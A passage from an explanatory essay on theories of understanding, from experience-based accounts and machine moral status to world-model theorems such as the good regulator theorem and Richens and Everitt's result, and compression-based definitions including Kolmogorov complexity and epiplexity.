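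The cause of the illusion is less clear. Gaviria and Corredor had 255 students rate their understanding of events in their country's history, some of them under time pressure and while memorising patterns and syllables. Neither this extra load nor how desirable it seemed to know about the event had a direct effect on the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work, since "How does this work?" can mean either. If so, the first rating might be a fair answer to the easier question of how to use the device. The training on the scale should have made this confusion less likely, but people who confuse the two kinds of knowledge can't tell them apart by consulting their sense of understanding.

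Scientists may be no less prone than other people to the illusion that they understand things more deeply than they do, according to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009). *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that search engines and AI could make this illusion worse, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

These results are strong evidence against identifying understanding with a feeling that one understands. They don't refute Bourget, who says that grasping P means experiencing P, not experiencing one's own understanding. A person can feel sure she understands zips without any experience of how the teeth lock together. But he also thinks that many experiences of thinking go unnoticed, because reporting an experience requires memory and language. If so, a person's report is poor evidence of whether she has the experience his theory requires,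 which makes the theory hard to test.

### Understanding without awareness

Block holds that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur unconsciously. Some recent evidence comes from patients under general anaesthesia for epilepsy surgery. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* reports that researchers played short stories to the patients while recording hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain associated with memory. The neurons' activity differed between nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the researchers could use it to predict upcoming words. They suggest that language comprehension does not require consciousness.

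"Comprehension" may be too strong a word, because neurons that respond differently to nouns and verbs don't show that a patient followed the plot. The study also covered only one type of anaesthesia and one brain region. *The neural correlates of shared and individual experience* compared people who were awake, moderately sedated and deeply sedated, with and without a story playing. In two brain networks, the story's effect on the similarity between people's activity depended on how sedated they were. People may therefore need awareness to follow a story, even if their brains can sort its words without it.

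The patients had also learned their language while conscious. Bourget could treat them like the sleeping Mary, who keeps her grasp of red because she can experience it when she wakes. So the anaesthesia study is evidence that much language processing can happen without experience, but it can't show whether something that has never been conscious could understand a story.

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that understanding mostly doesn't depend on consciousness, and that where it does, it depends on forms of access consciousness that current AI models can replicate. *Access consciousness*, which Block distinguishes from phenomenal consciousness, is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. This gives a different explanation of Annie's visit, which is that it made what she knew about cattle available to the part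 of her mind that decides what to buy.

Masley compares words like "grasp" to "lift". Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift does. Bourget compares them to "fish". People who knew no biology were wrong to call whales fish, because the word is meant to group animals by their deeper nature. He thinks "grasp" should likewise name whatever unites the clear human cases, which he takes to be experience.

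Bourget's choice of clear cases matters a great deal. Tara could already reason well about the Sun, so her experience was almost the only thing left to improve. If he had started with the child and the electrician, the most obvious difference would have been in what each can explain and predict. Even if he is right about what "understanding" means, the practical consequences may be small. XYZ on Putnam's Twin Earth isn't water, but it quenches thirst just as well. Bourget accepts that machines can produce outputs much like ours without experience, so his theory gives a doctor no reason to expect worse diagnoses from an unconscious model.

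### Grief and love

Emotions are the hardest case for people who think understanding needs no experience. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter may be able to define the word and follow any film about it, but her mother means that she hasn't experienced it.

One reply is to distinguish understanding how grief affects people from understanding what grief is like. A counsellor who has never lost anyone can understand its effects, for example that a widower may go on laying two places at the table. It is reasonable to concede that understanding what grief is like takes having felt something similar, but this doesn't imply that understanding law, physics or grammar requires conscious experience.

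But the two targets are hard to separate. Suppose the widower can't throw away his wife's toothbrush. A language model trained on enough memoirs could predict this and explain that throwing it away would hurt. Someone who thinks experience is essential will say that the model has only the word "hurt", just as Mary in her room had only the word "red". The model's defender can reply that it also knows what such hurt makes people do, but Mary also knew a great deal about red without having seen it.

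Theories that tie understanding to experience can differ on whether the experience has to last. A woman whose husband died when she was thirty may be unable to bring the feeling back at eighty, but still know exactly what to say to a friend whose husband has just died. On Bourget's theory she has lost some of her grasp of grief, because she is no longer disposed to have the experience. If she needed the experience only to build her model of grief, as Chen and colleagues suggest in the case of love, she understands it as well as ever. Many people would probably say that she does. If they are right, experiments would have to settle whether reading could build the same model.

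People seem to want more than the right words. Chen and colleagues describe an "artificial empathy paradox", in which an AI system's empathy loses its perceived value once people realise it is artificial. This might be because they think the machine doesn't understand them, or because they wanted someone to feel sorry for them.

### What understanding would show about moral status

Many philosophers think a being matters morally if it can feel, and especially if it can suffer. If they are right, whether evidence of understanding is also evidence of moral status depends on how understanding relates to experience.

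| View | What it would mean if a machine understood something |
|---|---|
| Understanding is an ability or an internal model | Nothing about whether it feels anything |
| A feeling usually accompanies understanding in people | At most a weak hint, since machines may lack the feeling |
| Some understanding, such as of love, can only come from experience | If it understood love, it has felt love at some time |
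| All understanding includes experience | It is conscious, or has been |

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes functional understanding from human-like understanding, and advises against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs, desires or moral standing. Masley likewise argues that AI models understand, but does not assume that they have phenomenal consciousness.

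If all understanding includes experience, a machine can't be more likely to understand than to be conscious. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure, from exam results, that a model understands contract law, and then comes to accept this view. She must now either be at least 90% sure the model is conscious or become less sure that it understands. Becoming less sure is more reasonable, because the exam tested an ability and she no longer thinks an ability is enough for understanding. So this view, which ties understanding most closely to moral status, also makes understanding much harder to establish.

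Being conscious may not be enough for moral status either. If a machine experienced only the logical structure of sentences, and nothing ever felt good or bad to it, it is unclear how anyone could harm it. But an AI therapist that understood its patients' grief the way Annie understood the cattle's misery, by feeling some of it, would suffer too. Chen and colleagues point out that pursuing this kind of understanding raises the question of what we would owe sentient machines. Such obligations would give developers a reason to prefer a therapist that knows what to say but feels nothing.

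A lack of understanding is no evidence that a being doesn't matter morally, since a newborn baby can feel the pain of a burn without understanding anything about fire.

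## Internal models, and what competence proves about them

Dr Decode ranked EQUATION above LOOK-UP because of what EQUATION has inside, and didn't ask whether it feels anything. Many AI researchers think similarly and call the thing inside a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors the parts and relations of a domain and that the system uses to act or answer. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no agreed precise definition, and existing definitions exclude different things.

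Several theorems seem to show that any sufficiently competent agent must have a world model. If they do, we could sometimes use Dr Benchmark's exams to answer Dr Decode's question without looking inside the agent.

### Two definitions of a world model

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define world models as homomorphic (structure-preserving) representations of real-world processes. For a process that moves from one state to the next, this means that

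h(T(s)) = T′(h(s))

where T takes the world from state s to the next state, h maps each state of the world to its stand-in in the model, and T′ moves the model forward. Letting the world run and then modelling the result gives the same answer as modelling the start and letting the model run. The mapping h can discard a great deal, so a model of a dropped stone can ignore its colour. Yildirim and Paul also require the model to capture the process efficiently, as the physics engine in a video game does. That excludes LOOK-UP, which stores the results of falls but has nothing that corresponds to falling.

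They distinguish *worldly* knowledge, which a system has by using a world model, from *instrumental* knowledge, which is the ability to do tasks well. In 2023 they asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. They suggest GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded. GPT-4 is long out of date, but changing the words while keeping the physics the same is still a good way to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart.

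Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, wanted a definition that experimenters could check. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let W be the possible states of a living room. A camera turns the room into an image (α: W → X), and a neural network turns the image into activations (f₁: X → Z) and the activations into motor commands (f₂: Z → Y). Let M be a simplified picture of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain M as a world model if there are simple functions φ: W → M and g: Z → M such that, for every state w of the room,

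φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

In other words, reading the robot's position off the activations gives the same result as measuring it in the room. Experimenters have to decide beforehand what counts as simple. They often require g to be linear, which means that each coordinate on the floor plan is a weighted sum of activations. Without a limit like this the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough g could compute the position itself instead of just reading it off.

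Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial cases:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function reads M straight off the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain, in roughly linear form, which capital belongs to which country. Finding this inside a network that took such counts as its input would show little about the network.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function reads M off the output. A network that developers train to report the robot's position obviously has to contain the position.
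- It is *causal* if M determines some aspect of what the network does. In 2017 researchers found a neuron that tracked how positive a review was, in a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. When they fixed the neuron at 0 the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at 1 it wrote positive text.

This definition excludes a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards by looking up the moves so far in a table, even if it is never wrong. But it is weaker than Yildirim and Paul's in that it covers only the present state of the world. A network could contain a perfect floor plan but nothing that corresponds to the robot moving. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. That is a large omission for understanding why a house burned down, since someone can know exactly where the loose joint is without knowing what it will do.

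### Understanding as a model of parts and relations

In 2016 Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues defined understanding in terms of models. Bieger and Thórisson restate the definition formally in *Evaluating Understanding*. A phenomenon Φ is a set of parts and their relations, causal or otherwise. The inward relations, R_in, connect the parts of Φ to each other, and the outward relations, R_out, connect those parts to the rest of the world. An agent understands Φ perfectly if its models capture these relations accurately and completely, and it understands Φ better the closer its models come to that.

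The child whose house burned down knows a little of R_out, that faulty wiring can cause a fire, but nothing of R_in. An engineer might have the opposite problem, knowing exactly how a joint heats up but not that the wall behind it is timber. The definition therefore specifies what varies between degrees of understanding, which Wei's grades left open, but not how much each relation matters. Somebody still has to decide that missing the link between current and heat is worse than missing the link between the cable's colour and its year of manufacture.

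Bieger and Thórisson propose four tests, and illustrate them with a circuit that adds three binary digits after some delays:

- *Prediction* can run backwards as well as forwards. If the output of an AND gate is 1, both inputs were 1. If it is 0, three combinations of inputs are possible, and a system that understands the gate should be able to list them.
- *Goal achievement* might mean making one output 1 before time 10, without ever letting a certain other point in the circuit become 1, while controlling only two of the three inputs.
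- *Explanation* means explaining the phenomenon.
- *Re-creation* means producing a model of the whole phenomenon that leaves nothing unexplained. Physical rebuilding isn't required, or nobody could understand the solar system.

One view is that understanding is an internal property and that tests provide evidence of it. An agent with an accurate model may still fail a test, for example because it can't reason backwards, so failure doesn't prove that the agent lacks a model. Whether success proves that it has one is a mathematical question, at least when success means achieving goals.

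### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, gave an early answer. Let S be the state of a system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome that S and R jointly produce. For a heating system, these could be the weather, the heating power and the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

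H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z).

Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by how low it keeps the entropy of the outcomes, which is 0 if the outcome is always the same. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have matching structure. They inferred that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

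The theorem is much weaker than the claim in its title. It shows that among the most successful regulators, the simplest always responds the same way to the same state, so that R = h(S) for some function h. This is because randomising between two responses to one state either makes the outcome less predictable or has no benefit.

But h could be constant. If a house is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference indoors, the simplest good regulator is a heater fixed on one setting, which would be a model of the weather by the theorem's definition. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, say that it takes "some imagination" to get the usual lesson from the theorem. Li and colleagues say its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so the regulator never has to work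 out what that state is. And a regulator is good in the theorem's sense if it keeps the outcome steady, so a heating system that reliably kept a bedroom at 45°C would count as perfect.

John Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021 that makes the regulator's job harder. It receives some data X about the state and can keep only a memory M of the data. Later it receives a message that sets its goal, and then it must choose the best response. Suppose the possible goals are so varied that, for any two different probability distributions over S, some goal calls for different responses. Then

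if P(S | x₁) ≠ P(S | x₂), then M(x₁) ≠ M(x₂).

The smallest memory that is good enough holds exactly what the data imply about the state and nothing else.

A caretaker reads the forecast at noon and leaves a note for the evening shift. The chance of frost is 60% on Monday and 90% on Tuesday. If the evening shift only has to decide whether to turn on the heating, which is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 50%, the note can read "heating on" both days. If they may also have to decide whether to drain the pipes, which is worthwhile only above 80%, the two notes must differ. With enough possible decisions, the note has to convey the probability itself.

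The repaired theorem is an improvement because it puts the model in a definite place, the memory. But the memory could hold an arbitrary serial number for each distribution, which no simple function g could decode. A regulator could therefore satisfy the repaired theorem and still have no world model by Li and colleagues' definition.

### Causal models and changes of environment

Unlike Wentworth, who varies the goal, Richens and Everitt keep the goal fixed and vary the environment, and the model they recover is causal. A *causal Bayesian network* is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. To predict what happens if someone forces a variable X to the value x, written do(X = x), we delete the arrows into X, set X to x and leave everything else unchanged.

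The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question:

- *Association*: if there are scorch marks around a socket, how likely is a fire?
- *Intervention*: how likely would a fire be if we painted over the marks, or tightened the joint?
- *Counterfactual*: this house burned down, but would it have done so if the joint had been tight?

Answers at one level generally don't determine the answers at the next. For example, scorch marks and fires occur together, but this doesn't show that painting over the marks would prevent fires.

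Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision to maximise some utility. It assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables the utility depends on, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk, and that the best decision depends on the environment. The environment then changes through *local interventions*, which alter a variable regardless of the others, or through random mixtures of them. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions.

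If the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the whole causal network of variables that affect its utility, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If it falls short of the best expected utility by at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate network. For small δ, the errors in the network's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the network may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well after any such change.

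The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent wins a point for betting correctly on whether a house will catch fire, and we want to know p, the chance of a fire if we loosen a joint. We tell the agent that with probability q we will loosen the joint, and otherwise we will make sure there is no fire. The chance of a fire is then qp, so an optimal agent bets on a fire only if qp is more than ½. If it switches its bet when q reaches 0.625, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. A similar series of bets gives the chance of a fire if we tighten the joint. If that chance is 0.1, we have learned from the bets alone that the joint affects the chance of a fire.

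Richens and Everitt conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model. Their premise is demanding because it requires the agent to be robust to every local intervention on every relevant variable. An agent that handles a smaller range of changes may need only part of the causal model.

Even the full network is enough to answer only questions at Pearl's first two levels. Suppose half of all houses with old wiring burn down, whether or not the owner fits a certain device. The device might do nothing, or it might save every house that would have burned and burn every house that would have stood. The probabilities under every intervention are the same in both cases, so an agent can make perfect decisions without knowing which is true. But if a particular house burned down with the device, it would also have burned without it in the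 first case, and would have stood in the second. Understanding why that house burned down may therefore require the third level.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) again vary the goal in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as any estimate P̂, with bounded error, of the environment's transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that each state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities don't change.

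A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem is that the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action for every history and goal, determines an estimate P̂ for every transition with

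|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A sticky door shows how the extraction works. The door has two states, open and shut, and a robot can push or pull. Pushing the shut door opens it with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it shut. Pulling the open door always shuts it. To recover the 0.7 from the robot's choices alone, we give it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- start with a push, then try ten times to push the shut door open, and succeed at most k times;
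- start with a pull, then try ten times to push the shut door open, and succeed more than k times.

The first action only commits the robot to one alternative and doesn't count as an attempt. After each success, the robot pulls the door shut and tries again. Ten attempts give a goal of depth 21. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only commit to the more likely alternative.

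| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Pull |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Pull |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Push |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Push |

As we raise k from 0, an optimal robot switches from pulling to pushing at k = 7, so our estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since the robot would switch at 7 for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

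Longer goals pin the number down more closely. For a true probability of 0.7, the theorem limits the error as follows.

| Attempts | Goal depth | Largest error, δ = 0 | Largest error, δ = 0.5 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

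Making goals a hundred times deeper cuts the limit to a tenth. For agents close to optimal, the error falls faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Most surprisingly, the last column shows that even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must encode an accurate model, provided it keeps up that standard on very long goals.

The extracted model can miss rare events. With ten attempts, an optimal robot will bet on no successes if each attempt has less than about a 0.067 chance of succeeding, and the estimate is then 0. So if the door came off its hinges once in a hundred pushes, the extracted model would leave that out, even though the owner would want to know about it.

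An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. To open the door now, the robot has to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not whether pushing works 70% of the time or 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer any useful limits on these probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind.

They also tested a simplified version of the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of the agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes the theorem more relevant to real agents, which never meet its conditions exactly. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain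 World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to cope with many changes in its environment. If smoke and heat always rise together, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know which is the cause only if someone interferes with one of them, for instance by setting off a smoke machine.

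### Whether the model is in the agent

Suppose we write the robot's first actions on a card, with "pull" for k from 0 to 6 and "push" for k from 7 to 10. Someone who has never seen the door could work out from the card that a push opens it about 70% of the time. The card holds that information, but nothing on it represents a probability or uses one to choose an action. Similarly, if LOOK-UP lists a fall of 19.6 metres in two seconds, a reader can calculate g from the entry, although LOOK-UP never calculates it.

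The same is true on a larger scale. A giant table that listed a good action for every history and every goal would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem just as well as an agent that plans, because the proof uses only the policy, not what produces it. So the theorem holds for a machine like Block's. Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

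The same gap can arise with a neural network. Given the goal with k = 7, the network only has to choose pushing over pulling. Someone can recover the value 0.7 by comparing its choices for many values of k. The theorem doesn't require the network's activations on any one occasion to contain that value, so the network may not meet Li and colleagues' definition.

| Definition | What has to exist | Would a giant table of actions qualify? |
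|---|---|---|
| Yildirim and Paul | An efficient representation that preserves the structure of a process | No |
| Li and colleagues | An internal state from which a simple function reads the state of the world | No, unless its row numbers happened to encode that state simply |
| Bieger and Thórisson | Accurate models of a phenomenon's parts and relations | Only if a list of actions counts as a model |
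| Richens and colleagues | A policy that determines the transition probabilities | Yes |

Defenders of the theorem can first reply that the 0.7 must come from the robot, because the extraction procedure is the same for every agent and environment it covers and contains nothing about this door. That makes the procedure much better than the matching Newman complained about, in which a clever enough pairing can reveal any structure in anything.

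They can add, as in the usual reply to Block, that nothing could store so large a table. A real agent has to compute its actions from something far smaller, and whatever it uses, the extraction procedure can recover the transition probabilities from its choices. Storing the probability 0.7 and working out each choice from it also takes less space than storing a separate rule for every goal, so a compact agent most likely has the model and uses it.

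This reply is strong, but it adds a premise about economy that the theorem doesn't contain. Training doesn't guarantee the most economical solution, and a network could combine a partial model with many rules of thumb. The added premise also makes competence only evidence of what is inside the agent, as with Block's machine.

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the agent has the model or merely determines it. Richens and colleagues hope, for example, that safety researchers could extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. The number of questions required may be the greater obstacle. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and recovering each from goals with 100 attempts, testing one value of k at a time, would take about 200,000 questions. A kitchen has far more states and would require many more questions.

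The extracted model also describes the environment itself, which may differ from the agent's view of it. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover the agent's view if the agent's choices are consistent enough with some model it has. But that version assumes the agent has a model, so it can't help prove that one exists.

The theorems also don't much help the doctor deciding whether to trust an AI system's diagnosis. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. If she can still judge their risks well after any such change, she must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect each other, and so must an AI system that can do the same. But a doctor with an unusual patient doesn't yet know whether the system still judges risks well after such changes, so she would have to establish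 the competence she hoped to infer before she could apply the theorem.

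## Understanding as compression

Defenders of AI point out that nothing could store Block's list of conversations, so a real system that performed as well would need something more compact inside. Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and hold that understanding a subject consists in having a compact description of it from which one can recover the details. On this view, Block's machine would understand nothing even if its list could be stored, because the list is as long as the conversations on it.

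### From unified science to short programs

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. The paths of cannonballs and the orbits of planets were separate facts until Newton derived both from the same laws. Philip Kitcher later emphasized arguments, holding that scientists advance understanding by using the same few patterns of reasoning to derive many phenomena.

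Both versions need a way of counting. Anyone can turn two laws into one by writing "and" between them, but "planets move in ellipses and copper conducts electricity" doesn't unify them. According to David Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Ioannis Votsis requires that evidence for one part of a unified hypothesis also support the other parts, and calls hypotheses that fail this test "monstrous". Another solution is to count bits instead of laws, since joining two laws with "and" doesn't make them shorter.

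In the 1960s several mathematicians, including Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, worked out how to do this. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every x. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly don't, because fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more. Chaitin drew the moral in a slogan: comprehension is compression.

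No program can calculate K for every string, so in practice people use a *two-part code*. They choose a hypothesis H from some fixed range and add up

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever someone who knows H still needs to be told to recover the data D exactly. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total, and it compresses the data only if that total is less than the length of the data written out in full.

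### A thousand falls, counted in bits

Suppose a camera records how far a steel ball 5 cm wide has fallen, to the nearest millimetre, every 0.002 seconds for two seconds. That gives 1,000 distances of up to about 19,500 mm, each of which takes 15 bits to write down. LOOK-UP would store all 15,000 bits.

EQUATION would store the formula ½gt², which we can assume takes 300 bits, and a correction for each measurement. The formula leaves out air resistance, which puts the ball about 14 cm behind the prediction after two seconds. If the camera is also off by up to 7 mm either way, there are about 150 possible corrections, so each takes 8 bits. Including air resistance in the formula might add 200 bits, but the corrections would then cover only the camera's errors, which have 15 possible values and take 4 bits each.

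| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for what is left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of distances | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| ½gt² with corrections | 300 | 8,000 | 8,300 |
| Formula with air resistance, with corrections | 500 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Curve through every point, with 1,000 coefficients | 15,000 or more | 0 | 15,000 or more |

The code gets longer with a formula's errors as well as its complexity, so the crude formula needs a longer code than the one that includes air resistance. The curve through every point fits the data exactly, but only because it also fits the camera's errors, and it would predict the next fall badly.

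With only ten measurements the ranking changes, because the table takes 150 bits and the simple formula with its corrections takes 380. The formula doesn't become shorter until the 43rd measurement, and it would be odd if a physicist started to understand falling objects at that point. A defender can reply, as Friedman might, that the same formula also covers every other falling object, so we should spread its 300 bits over far more than ten measurements.

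### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, turned the slogan into a definition. Person A understands an object better than person B does, in a given context, to the extent that A has a representation of it, and a process for unpacking that representation, such that:

- together they can generate more information about the object, of a kind that is useful in the context;
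- this includes some information about which information is relevant there;
- the representation is accurate;
- it has a shorter description length.

The object can be anything, such as an event, a person, a painting or a theory. A can do better than B either by generating more from an equally long description or by generating the same from a shorter one. Wilkenfeld adds that the pair must not generate too many falsehoods. Otherwise a single contradiction would give someone perfect understanding, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

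Wilkenfeld knew a student who had memorised an entire proof about a system of logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the plan of the proof, the rules of the system and how this type of argument works, and can rebuild the rest.

The definition also rules out the child who learned the electrician's sentence by heart, although she passed Wei's test of having a second explanation. She has a compact representation but no process for unpacking it, whereas the electrician can use the same sentence to work out what will happen to an extension lead. Wilkenfeld would probably allow a little understanding to the child who knows only that faulty wiring caused the fire. He allows it to his six-year-old daughter, who knows that he was late because a meeting ran long, though he thinks his wife, who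 has sat through such meetings, understands it better.

### Descriptions that are too slow or too hard to read

The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine whether White can force a win. With unlimited time, a short program could work out perfect play from them, though nobody could run it to the end. But a beginner who has just read the rules doesn't understand chess as well as a grandmaster.

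In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a measure of what the beginner is missing, called *logical depth*. In a simplified version, the depth of x is the shortest time in which any program of nearly minimal length can print it:

depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

where s is a small allowance. Alternating digits are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. Coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest program simply contains them. A complete table of perfect chess moves is presumably very deep. Someone with a short description of a deep object still has almost all the work to do.

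Depth is a property of the object, though, and understanding also depends on the agent. Leonid Levin's measure takes running time into account by adding its logarithm to the program's length. This adds very little, since running a million times as long increases the total by only about 20 bits. A fixed time limit would work better for an agent with a deadline, such as a doctor who needs a diagnosis today.

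A description can also be short but useless to the person who has it. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". "Not p" becomes p | p, and "p or q" becomes (p | p) | (q | q). Paul Humphreys used this system as an objection to Friedman and Kitcher, because it is more unified than the usual ones but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replied that most people could learn its proofs only by rote, so the system compresses nothing for them.

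Wilkenfeld's reply makes understanding depend on who is unpacking the compressed description. He had people in mind, and thought it reasonable that a pattern in strings of symbols might help a computer store a proof without counting as human understanding. For an AI system, we would have to ask what the system itself can unpack, and it may be able to extract a great deal from a description that no person could read.

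### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random strings, which contain nothing to understand. Theorists therefore divide a description into a structured part and a random part. The *sophistication* of x is the length of the shortest program for a set S of which x is a typical member:

soph(x) = min { K(S) : K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c }

Here |S| is the number of members of S, and c is a small allowance. The condition means that even someone who knows S can't describe x much more briefly than by giving its number on a list of S's members. For the falling ball, S could be all the sequences of distances that stay within 7 mm of the formula with air resistance. Specifying S takes about 500 bits. Since S has 15¹⁰⁰⁰ members, picking out the camera's actual readings takes about 3,900 more bits, which are noise.

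Sophistication still assumes unlimited computing time. It is also hard to apply, because a theorem by Chaitin implies that nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit. For typical computers, that limit is a few thousand bits, far less than the terabytes that leading AI models store.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, keep the division into structure and noise but add a time limit. Let X be a random source of data. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data and run within time T, let P* be the one that minimises

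|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over the data that X might produce. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The *epiplexity* of X is |P*|, the structure that an observer with time T can extract. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is everything that still looks random to that observer.

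The time limit makes a large difference for the pseudorandom numbers used in cryptography. A generator might expand a secret key of 256 bits into a million bits. The output has tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because the key and the generator reproduce it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer who can't run impractically long calculations, such output has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. This fits the ordinary judgment that someone without the key understands nothing about the numbers.

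They also trained language models on *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state after 48 steps. They soon had nothing left to learn under rule 15, and they made no progress under rule 30. They kept improving slowly under rule 54, where the measured epiplexity was much higher. All three rules are equally short to state, so the length of a rule doesn't show how much there is for a limited observer to learn.

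Higher epiplexity does not necessarily mean better understanding. In a further experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose as the available computing power increased, then dropped abruptly. It probably dropped because the model had found the rule itself and had enough computing power to apply it one step at a time, so it no longer needed a large stock of facts about the patterns that the rule produces.

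The structure may also be irrelevant to the task. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the final position placed before the moves, so the models had to work backwards. This order had higher epiplexity than the usual one. Models trained on it were better at judging which side was ahead than models trained on the usual order, but about equally good at chess puzzles. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which studies an approximation to epiplexity that is easier to compute, similarly finds that how well an observer can predict a representation does not always match how useful it is to a later learner.

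### Compact but false

A two-part code penalises a false theory only for its mistakes on the data being encoded. If almost every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass, "grass means cow" is a short rule that needs few corrections. Freeborn calls this the wrong kind of compression, and concludes that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

On his account, a system understands a property of a target if four conditions hold. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target. The model tracks the property without memorising it. Stable links connect the parts of the model to parts of the target, and the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately. To test for memorising, he changes things that shouldn't matter and checks that the prediction stays the same:

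prediction(ω) ≈ prediction(π(ω))

for every situation ω and every irrelevant change π. A system that relies on grass will fail when the cow is on a beach. But the tester has to know beforehand which changes are irrelevant, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on our interests. The doctor with the unusual patient had the same difficulty in deciding which earlier cases were similar.

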